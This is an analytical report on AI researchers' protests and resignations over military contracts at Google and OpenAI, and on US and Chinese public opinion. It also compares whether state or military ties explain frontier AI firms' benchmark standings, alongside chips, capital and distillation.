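The most detailed surveys date from 2019 and 2020, before companies sold general-purpose chatbots. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. In September and October 2019, 524 people (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Each respondent saw two of three kinds of military work and rated how much they would support or oppose researchers in their country doing each one.

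The answers depended heavily on the task. Of all respondents, 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, 20% on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and only 6% on military logistics. Zhang and colleagues then asked the opponents what they would do if their own organisation took on the work. Of those who opposed autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid the project and 42% (31% of all respondents) said they would resign or threaten to.

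The 31% figure includes people who would only threaten to resign, which they can say in a survey without consequence. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and they had fewer citations. The survey is therefore weaker evidence about the researchers companies most want to hire.

A survey by Georgetown's CSET found less hostility. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) draws on 160 replies to a survey emailed to about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies between March and May 2020, a 4% response rate. Respondents said whether they felt "negative, neutral, or positive" about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project. Of these, 38% felt positive, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative. Only 7% felt extremely negative.

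Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment in which each person read about one randomly chosen contract that their employer might bid for. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with only 42% (eight people) of the 19 who read about augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers in combat. Because the groups were so small, the true figure for the headsets could be anywhere from about 20% to 65%. The results are better evidence that combat uses put people off than of how large the effect is.

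The survey had a 4% response rate, so the people who replied could easily differ from those who did not. Aiken and colleagues tried removing references to national security from the invitation, and the response rate did not noticeably change. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests the topic was not deterring people from responding.

A larger RAND survey of 1,178 software engineers, run from December 2020 to April 2021, found that at least a third of respondents from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI (Executive Gov, 2022). CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares the Georgetown and RAND surveys and concludes that most technology staff in both were willing to do Pentagon work, depending on its purpose. Zhang and colleagues' results look more negative partly because they asked about autonomous weapons, which select their own targets,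 unlike a soldier's headset.

These surveys are now mostly of historical interest. Respondents often said they would avoid a project they disliked, which was realistic when military AI meant a separate team building a separate product. Today an engineer who improves Google's Gemini improves it for both students and the Pentagon, so objectors have to protest, put up with the military use or quit. This might make them object more strongly, or they might feel less responsible because military use is such a small part of what they build. There does not seem to be a comparable survey of frontier developers' staff from 2025 or 2026 that could settle this.

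### Google's weapons pledge, 2018 to 2025

Google's staff won the best-known protest against military work. Google had an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and several resigned (about a dozen, according to press reports at the time). Google decided not to renew the contract and pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 59% of researchers supported Google's withdrawal and 9% opposed it.

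When other capable suppliers are willing, a staff veto at one firm mostly moves military work to its rivals. The veto at Google cost the company little. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, and staff emails mentioned hopes of $250 million a year, which would still have been only about 0.2% of parent company Alphabet's 2018 revenue. The Pentagon did not lose much either, because Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Some Microsoft staff objected to a Pentagon cloud contract in 2018, but the company bid anyway and won it in October 2019.

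Google's pledge was also narrower than it sounded. The company kept selling other services to the military, and in December 2022 it and three rivals won places on a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion in total. Google still had military ties during the pledge years, so comparing those years with the ones before or after is less informative.

Neither making the pledge nor dropping it had a visible effect on Google's hiring or models. While the pledge was in force, Google DeepMind solved the problem of predicting protein structures. But all eight researchers who wrote Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, left the company, mostly for startups, so any appeal the pledge had was not enough to keep them.

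Google removed the pledge from its website in February 2025. A month later it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which debuted at the top of a popular public ranking of chatbots. Google must have done most of the work on that model while the pledge still stood, so it would be unreasonable to credit the removal for the model's ranking.

### The letters of 2026

In February 2026, while Anthropic was resisting the Pentagon's terms, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". It asked both companies to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. The letter had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Nolan. Nearly 100 OpenAI employees had signed, according to an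 Atlantic report relayed by Hvylya's *Nearly 100 OpenAI Employees Back Anthropic's Red Lines*.

If about 800 of the signatories worked at Google, they were about 0.4% of Alphabet's roughly 190,000 employees. They were probably a much larger share of its AI staff, and some were senior. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* describes a separate letter in which more than 100 of Google's AI employees asked its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits. Dean and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI later signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

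None of this stopped the contracts, and OpenAI went ahead with its Pentagon agreement. On 27 April, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that hundreds of Google's AI researchers had signed a letter urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to keep the company's AI out of classified military work. The letter eventually had more than 600 signatures, but Google agreed to the Pentagon's terms that same week.

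Some of DeepMind's London staff then tried to form a union. The Communication Workers Union said 98% of its members at DeepMind backed the bid in a vote. But Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, notes that the vote did not include all of DeepMind's staff. The union would represent about 1,000 of them. The workers asked Google to restore the 2018 pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. The right to refuse would give them back the option that many survey respondents had relied on.

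| Company and year | Staff action | What the company did | Publicly known resignations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | More than 3,000 signed against Project Maven | Let the contract lapse and made its pledge | About a dozen |
| Microsoft, 2018 | Some employees asked it not to bid for a cloud contract | Bid and won | Unknown |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Nearly 100 signed the joint letter | Kept its agreement, adding wording on surveillance | At least one |
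| Google, 2026 | More than 600 signed against classified work | Signed the agreement | At least three |

Current and former Google employees told Nolan that cost-cutting and layoffs had weakened their bargaining power since 2018. This may be true of ordinary software engineers, but it is an odd explanation for top AI researchers, since rivals have been offering them enormous pay. Google probably also had more to lose by refusing in 2026, when the Pentagon had just tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, than in 2018, when it risked one small contract.

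Anthropic, the only frontier developer to refuse the Pentagon's terms, did so because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided to. Staff may have influenced him, but there is no sign that they forced the decision, so the refusal is a poor example of a staff veto holding back an American firm.

### Who left, and where they might go

In 2026, at least four people have publicly resigned from OpenAI or Google over military work. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left in March and said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got". *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director quit in June over the company's Pentagon contracts.

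Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, went public in July, saying the Pentagon deal lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance (Kanchwala, 2026, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*). In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes lobbying Dean over lunch and proposing a framework for government contracts, but the framework was never evaluated. The most recent case is Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori stopped work the day after Google announced the deal, used sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October.

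These numbers are far below what the 2019 survey would suggest. If 31% of the 1,000 London staff whom the union hopes to represent had quit, that would be 310 people. The comparison is a bit unfair, since Google signed a general agreement, not a contract to build autonomous weapons. Many people also leave without publicly giving a reason, or wait until they receive their shares. But a gap this large suggests that the survey answers mostly measured disapproval rather than intention to quit.

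Staff may be about as ready to quit as they were in 2018. About a dozen people resigned then for 3,000 signatures, or 0.4%, compared with three for 600 more recently, or 0.5%. If these counts are roughly right, the change at Google is that management is less willing to give in. This is only a guess, because there are so few cases and an unknown number of people left quietly.

A few departures could still matter if the people who left were important to developing models. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million, as much as a Pentagon award with a $200 million ceiling could pay in a year. But Kalinowski worked on hardware and Turner on safety, so their departures probably did little to slow their companies' next language models.

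A resignation helps a firm that refused military terms only if the employee then joins that firm. Liguori's farewell letter called racing to deploy AI agents in today's society "a terrible idea", so Liguori would be unlikely to join Anthropic. Military work may not be the main moral reason people leave, since Biddle also mentions a wave of AI researchers who quit because they feared that AI might turn against humanity.

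Anthropic was attracting its rivals' staff well before its refusal. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. These ratios partly reflect size, because Anthropic was smaller and had fewer people to lose. Anthropic was also a willing military supplier at the time, so its appeal must have had other causes, such as its growth or its reputation for safety. The refusal may have added to that appeal. Showing this would require figures on moves between these companies before and after February 2026, and even then Anthropic's soaring value could also explain a change.

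### What the American public thinks

Most Americans side with companies that want to limit how their products are used, though the size of the majority depends on the question. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 67% thought companies have a duty to limit what people do with their products, even against the government's wishes. When the choice was between company limits and full military access, support for the companies fell to 53%, with 29% preferring full access.

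Other polls show the same sensitivity to wording. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* offered voters a compromise between the company and the military as one answer, and 23% chose it, while 42% said the company should decide and 17% said the military should be able to use any important American technology. In an online poll of 1,251 likely voters for Demand Progress (2026), which campaigns against government surveillance, 53% said the government should not be able to force AI companies to give the military unrestricted access, and 66% said the same about access for analysing citizens' personal data.

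Among people who had heard of the dispute, 35% thought penalising Anthropic was necessary and 50% called it overreach, but Republicans in that group favoured the penalty by 44% to 39% (ITIF, 2026). A firm that refuses military terms therefore risks little with the general public but more with supporters of the administration that imposed the penalty. These polls measure opinions rather than purchases.

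### Chinese AI staff

There is almost no comparable evidence from China. So few researchers based in China answered Zhang and colleagues' survey that the paper leaves out their views on the American and Chinese militaries. Respondents who had studied in China as undergraduates trusted Chinese technology companies more than those who had studied in the United States did. But many of the China-educated group had since moved abroad, so their answers are a poor guide to what engineers at Alibaba think.

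No staff petition against PLA work at DeepSeek or Alibaba has become public, but this is weak evidence that employees approve. China does not allow independent unions, and publicly opposing defence work could bring punishment far worse than dismissal. Because China's intelligence law requires secrecy, many engineers might not know what their company does for the state.

Chinese technology workers do protest when the subject is less dangerous. In 2019 many of them joined 996.ICU, an online campaign against working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. They organised it on GitHub, an American site where they did not have to use their real names. Several Chinese companies' browsers blocked the page.

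Many Chinese engineers may sincerely support their military. When Aiken and colleagues asked Americans for the best reason to do Pentagon work, many mentioned protecting their country, and there is no reason to think Chinese staff are less patriotic. Researchers could survey them anonymously, but respondents might reasonably doubt the anonymity.

Chinese firms' legal duty to help the state has not stopped DeepSeek from building a strong team. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind its papers had never studied or worked outside China. China trains enough researchers to staff a frontier developer even if this duty puts off some foreigners and some of its own graduates. One cannot infer how many researchers object to the duty from how many emigrate, especially now that Beijing reportedly requires some AI staff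 to get permission to travel.

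## Comparing firms and countries at the frontier

In late 2026, the AI firms with the closest ties to their governments mostly don't have the best models. The highest-scoring model belongs to Anthropic, which the Pentagon has shut out of its systems, and the Chinese firms best known for state work are not China's strongest developers. This is only limited evidence against state ties giving firms a large advantage, because only about a dozen firms are near the frontier and they also differ in chips, money and methods.

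### Who leads

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index, weighting knowledge work, coding, science and general questions equally. On 8 December, the ten highest-ranked models all came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47.

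The lead changes quickly among the three American firms. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead the next day with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Three weeks later, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 61 but ranked third behind new models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

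The firm with China's best model has also changed repeatedly. In November 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model. DeepSeek V4 Pro led by April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 by July, and a MiniMax model by December. These firms' relations with Beijing changed far less often, so state ties can't explain which firm leads in a given month, though they might explain which firms are in the leading group.

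### How far behind China is

Huxiu puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 4 points in January and 18 in December, but much of that increase comes from new tests. When Artificial Analysis changed its index on 27 October, the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the leader grew from 3 points to 12, although the model was the same. The new index relies more on private questions and answers, which developers cannot train on. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest on one coding test, but scored 34% on a set of scientific research tasks, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

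The increase in the gap from 12 points to 18 since then is more meaningful. On the same tests, the best American score rose by 7 points in about six weeks, while the best Chinese score rose by 1.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against measuring all models with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Once the leading models get nearly everything right on an old test, a weaker model can match their scores while remaining well behind on harder work.

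A gap in months is easier to interpret than a gap in points. One finds the earliest American model that was about as capable as the Chinese one and counts the months between their releases. CAISI (2026) did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro with a method from exam marking, which estimates each model's capability and each task's difficulty together. On its scale,

odds of solving a task = 10^((capability − difficulty) / 400)

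CAISI estimated a capability of 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI put DeepSeek's lag at eight months because V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that much earlier.

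On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its model was only about two months behind. The two models scored 90% and 96% on a public set of science questions, but 44% and 78% on CAISI's private software test. CAISI may also be biased, since it belongs to the Commerce Department. When CAISI evaluated earlier DeepSeek models, its parent agency, NIST, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". But CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, and an independent research group, Epoch AI, gets a similar average.

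| Who made the estimate | What they compared | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| The commentator thezvi, in *On Kimi K3* | Kimi K3, July 2026 | At least 4 months, median guess 6 |
| Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University | Chinese models generally, October 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
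| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |

A lag of three to eight months fits most of this evidence. The lag was probably growing at the end of the year, and Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it might reach nine months. In July, however, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute had written that China had "caught up", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

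Percentages are a poor way to express the gap between US and Chinese models. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of about 3%, and CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* gives Stanford's figure of 2.7% on Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. In IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the votes, Google's best model had 1,527 points in November and Kimi K3 had 1,488. Kimi K3's score is 2.6% lower, and the 39-point difference means users would prefer Google's answer about 56% of the time. Arena's scale has no natural zero, so subtracting 1,000 points from every model would increase the gap to 7.4% without changing how often users prefer each model.

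### Close and distant ties within China

Comparing firms in the same country keeps the law the same and chip access at least similar. iFlytek is partly state-owned, and a former subsidiary sells to the PLA. SenseTime built much of its business on police and city contracts. CNAS's list of seven leading Chinese developers leaves out both firms but includes DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which have no publicly known PLA contracts.

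Zhipu complicates this pattern. It has state customers and investors and is on the Entity List. But in October its GLM-5.3 tied with DeepSeek's best model at 32 points, and by December GLM-5.4 had reached 42, five points behind MiniMax. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) described an earlier Zhipu model as the open-weight model most capable at hacking as of June, before Kimi K3 overtook it.

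The sanctions have not kept customers away from Zhipu either. China Daily reports that GLM 5.3 Flash was the third most used model on OpenRouter in the 30 days to 7 October, with about 55 trillion tokens (pieces of text). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was first with 85 trillion. But Zhipu's more capable model, GLM-5.4, is less competitive on price. Huxiu reports that it costs $5.08 per task on the index, five times as much as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which scores 15 points higher.

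A plausible explanation for iFlytek's and SenseTime's absence from CNAS's list of leaders has little to do with the state. Both built speech or vision businesses long before ChatGPT, whereas DeepSeek and Moonshot started in 2023 to work on language models. Baidu, another older firm, isn't on the list either, and its parent company has no state shareholder. Age alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Alibaba dates from 1999 and is on the list. But Alibaba has a huge cloud business and can afford to spend far more than iFlytek.

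### Anthropic, its American rivals and Mistral

Anthropic had supplied the American military since 2024, so avoiding military work does not explain its early success. But it released Claude Fable 5.2 more than eight months after the Pentagon excluded the company. Anthropic took first place despite that exclusion and the export order in June.

OpenAI and Google accepted the Pentagon's terms and are close behind. xAI also accepted them but had no model in the top ten in December. Its Grok 4.7 scored 1,638 on an October test of office work, below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 1,678. Among these four firms, military ties are not associated with either higher or lower standing.

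Amazon, another American firm, provides computing for the Pentagon's classified networks and can buy any chip it wants. Yet Raschka put Amazon's open-weights model, Ergo, 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far as Moonshot's. Amazon may have been aiming for a cheap model instead of a leading one.

Mistral has the support of the French state and access to American chips. In May 2025 its Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's capability index, below DeepSeek's R1, which was released four months earlier and scored 139.3, and OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8. Mistral signed its defence agreement with the armed forces ministry in January 2026, so the agreement could not have affected that score. Mistral's more obvious disadvantage is that it has far less money than the American leaders.

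The table gives standing on the Artificial Analysis index unless it names another measure. The compute column gives Epoch AI's estimate for one of the firm's 2025 models, in trillions of trillions of operations. Some of these estimates are speculative, including those for OpenAI, xAI and Alibaba.

| Firm | State tie | Funding | Training compute | Best model's standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Excluded from Pentagon systems | $30 billion raised in February 2026 | 33 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 65, first |
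| OpenAI | Pentagon agreements, including classified work | $122 billion round completed in March 2026 | 66 (GPT-5) | In the top three in November |
| Google | Pentagon agreements, including classified work | Parent company's profits; $91 billion of capital spending in 2025 | Unknown | 61, third in November |
| xAI | Pentagon agreements, including classified work | $20 billion raised in January 2026 | 500 (Grok 4) | Outside the top ten |
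| MiniMax | No known military sales | $620 million share listing | Unknown | 47, twelfth |
| Moonshot | No known military sales | Private investors | 4.2 (Kimi K2 Thinking) | 46 in October |
| Alibaba | On the 1260H list; denies military ties | Over $53 billion planned across three years | 15 (Qwen3-Max) | 26th in Arena's user votes |
| DeepSeek | PLA units use its open weights; no known sales | Its parent hedge fund | 3.6 (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 32 in October |
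| Zhipu | State customers and investors; Entity List | $558 million share listing | 4.4 (GLM-4.6) | 42 |
| iFlytek | 13.25% state-owned; Entity List | Stock market, including state shareholders | Unknown | Not among CNAS's seven leaders |
| SenseTime | Police contracts; on both American lists | Stock market, including state-backed funds | Unknown | Not among CNAS's seven leaders |
| Mistral | Agreement with the French armed forces | €1.7 billion raised in September 2025 | Unknown | 134.9 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025 |

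### Chips

American and Chinese firms differ most obviously in computing power. David Feith, who supports export controls, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei also makes far fewer chips. Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American developer has computing power equivalent to 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, over 36 times as much as DeepSeek.

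The compute shortage limits what Chinese firms can sell as well as what they can train. In July Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked compute, according to a summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university, of a South China Morning Post article. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) links to a report that Zhipu's next model may slip from November into 2027, and that Moonshot's releases could come a year or more apart instead of every six months. EconoTimes is a weak source, so these delays need better confirmation.

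People disagree about how much the controls matter. Chris McGuire argues in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that the American lead is holding and the controls are working. An article in Lawfare objects that the gap narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. Both could be right, because the gap may be narrower than it was in 2022 but wider than it would have been without controls. Nobody has a good estimate of how Chinese developers would have done with all the chips they wanted, which is needed to measure the controls' effect.

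Whether chip access is a confounder is also debatable. Suppose the United States leads China by seven months, and China's chip shortage accounts for five of them. If Washington restricted chips because of China's military-civil fusion, those five months result from China's state ties, and an analysis that adjusts for chips would wrongly remove them. If Washington would have restricted a rival's chips anyway, the five months have nothing to do with firms' military duties. State ties probably explain part of the five months, since the United States fears both China's army and its general technological rise.

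Either way, the controls apply to every Chinese developer, so they reveal little about whether one firm's military ties hurt it relative to another's.

### Private capital and state money

American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025 and Chinese private investment was $12.4 billion, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to Stanford figures that CIW reports. CIW adds that Chinese state investment funds complicate the comparison.

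Adding the earlier estimate of about $21 billion a year from Chinese government funds raises the Chinese total to about $33 billion and lowers the ratio to roughly 9 to 1, if none of that money is already in the private figure. This comparison is crude because the $21 billion is an average over a decade and most of it probably went to firms far from the frontier. Still, it suggests that state investment replaces only a small part of the private money that Chinese developers lack.

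Large companies also pay for computing from their own profits, which the investment figures may not include. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet's capital spending in 2025 was about five times that annual amount, though not all of it was for AI.

Governments can lower the price of computing too. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Chinese local governments were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. The Chinese subsidy is less valuable because firms must use weaker chips to get it. Yu Xiaohui, the former president of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that domestic chips often use different software systems,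 so developers need extra time to adapt their models.

Luong describes Chinese developers as constrained by American chip controls but backed by sustained state support. That support does not fully offset the controls, because the strongest Chinese firms seem to lack good chips more than money.

Capital may also explain why the United States has more leading models than China. Stanford's index counts 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). That gap is smaller than one might expect, given that the United States has 23 times as much private money.

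### Better methods and borrowed outputs

The gap is so small partly because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. According to Epoch AI, Kimi K2 Thinking used about a fifth as much training compute as GPT-4 but scored 23 points higher than GPT-4's June 2023 version. For comparison, it puts the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at 8 points.

More compute does not guarantee a better model, even among firms in the same country. xAI used an estimated 7.6 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored slightly lower. The estimates are uncertain, and OpenAI had an extra month, but a difference in skill between the two firms could easily hide any effect of xAI's military contracts.

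Chinese firms can also train their models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones by exploiting loopholes in export policy and distilling on a large scale. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation as one of several ways around the chip controls, along with smuggling chips and using foreign hardware remotely. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) counters that distillation is a widely accepted industry technique. That is true, but it doesn't show how much distillation helps Chinese firms.

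Kimi K3's uneven abilities provide some indirect evidence of distillation. The model came close to the American leaders on general tests, but on a test of 41 browser vulnerabilities it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which the leading models managed in 20 cases on average. It also completed 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. American developers block most requests for attack code, so a firm copying their models would collect few examples of it. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into training for hacking.

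American firms and agencies took stronger measures against distillation in the summer and autumn of 2026, and Chinese developers released no flagship models for about two months. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, considers the release a clear counterexample to the claim that Chinese progress depends on distillation. Moonshot also attributes K3's gains to its own design work.

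One improved model shows that progress is possible without easy distillation, but not that it is as fast. Moonshot could have built on K3, which it trained before the crackdown, or used outputs it had already collected. The gap widened after October, as one would expect if distillation had been important, but American firms were also releasing models unusually quickly and Chinese firms were short of chips.

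### What a dozen firms can rule out

Anthropic has led for at least a while without the Pentagon's business, so a firm does not always need that business to lead. iFlytek and SenseTime have state investors and government contracts but are not at the frontier, so such support is not always enough. Moonshot and DeepSeek have come within months of the frontier despite a legal duty to help China's intelligence services.

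Moderate effects, however, would not be detectable from the rankings. Suppose a military contract diverts a firm's engineers and lowers its score on the Artificial Analysis index by 2 points. That loss could drop the firm from first place, but it is small compared with the 7 points by which the best American score rose in six weeks.

The patterns within each country could also be luck. If military ties made no difference, the only one of the four American firms without a Pentagon agreement would still rank first a quarter of the time. In the Chinese comparison, suppose Zhipu ranks third of the six firms, with iFlytek and SenseTime last. There are 20 ways to place three closely tied firms among six ranks, and two are at least this unfavourable to them, so chance alone would produce such a result 10% of the time. Even that figure overstates the evidence that ties matter, since people usually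 pick DeepSeek and Moonshot for such comparisons because their models are good.

Comparing the two countries provides even weaker evidence, because there is only one case on each side. Adding France helps only a little. Mistral's position suggests that access to American chips is not enough without a lot of capital, but it provides no clear evidence about defence ties.

### Whether the tie or the success came first

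Governments seek out firms that are already ahead. The Pentagon gave its 2025 awards to four companies that had strong models. xAI got its award on 14 July, five days after releasing Grok 4, so the award can't have helped it build that model. In China, the PLA tenders naming DeepSeek also came after R1 had made the company famous.

Leading firms also attract restrictions, as the order against Claude Fable 5 and Beijing's reported travel limits suggest. A ranking could therefore make government interference look harmless, or even helpful, when strong models were the reason governments interfered.

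The order of events is more informative than the rankings. iFlytek and SenseTime had close state ties years before language models became important, but those ties did not bring them to the frontier. DeepSeek drew official attention only after its rise. If its releases slowed relative to Moonshot's as official interest grew, that would be some evidence that the attention hindered it, provided the two firms' chip supplies had not changed.
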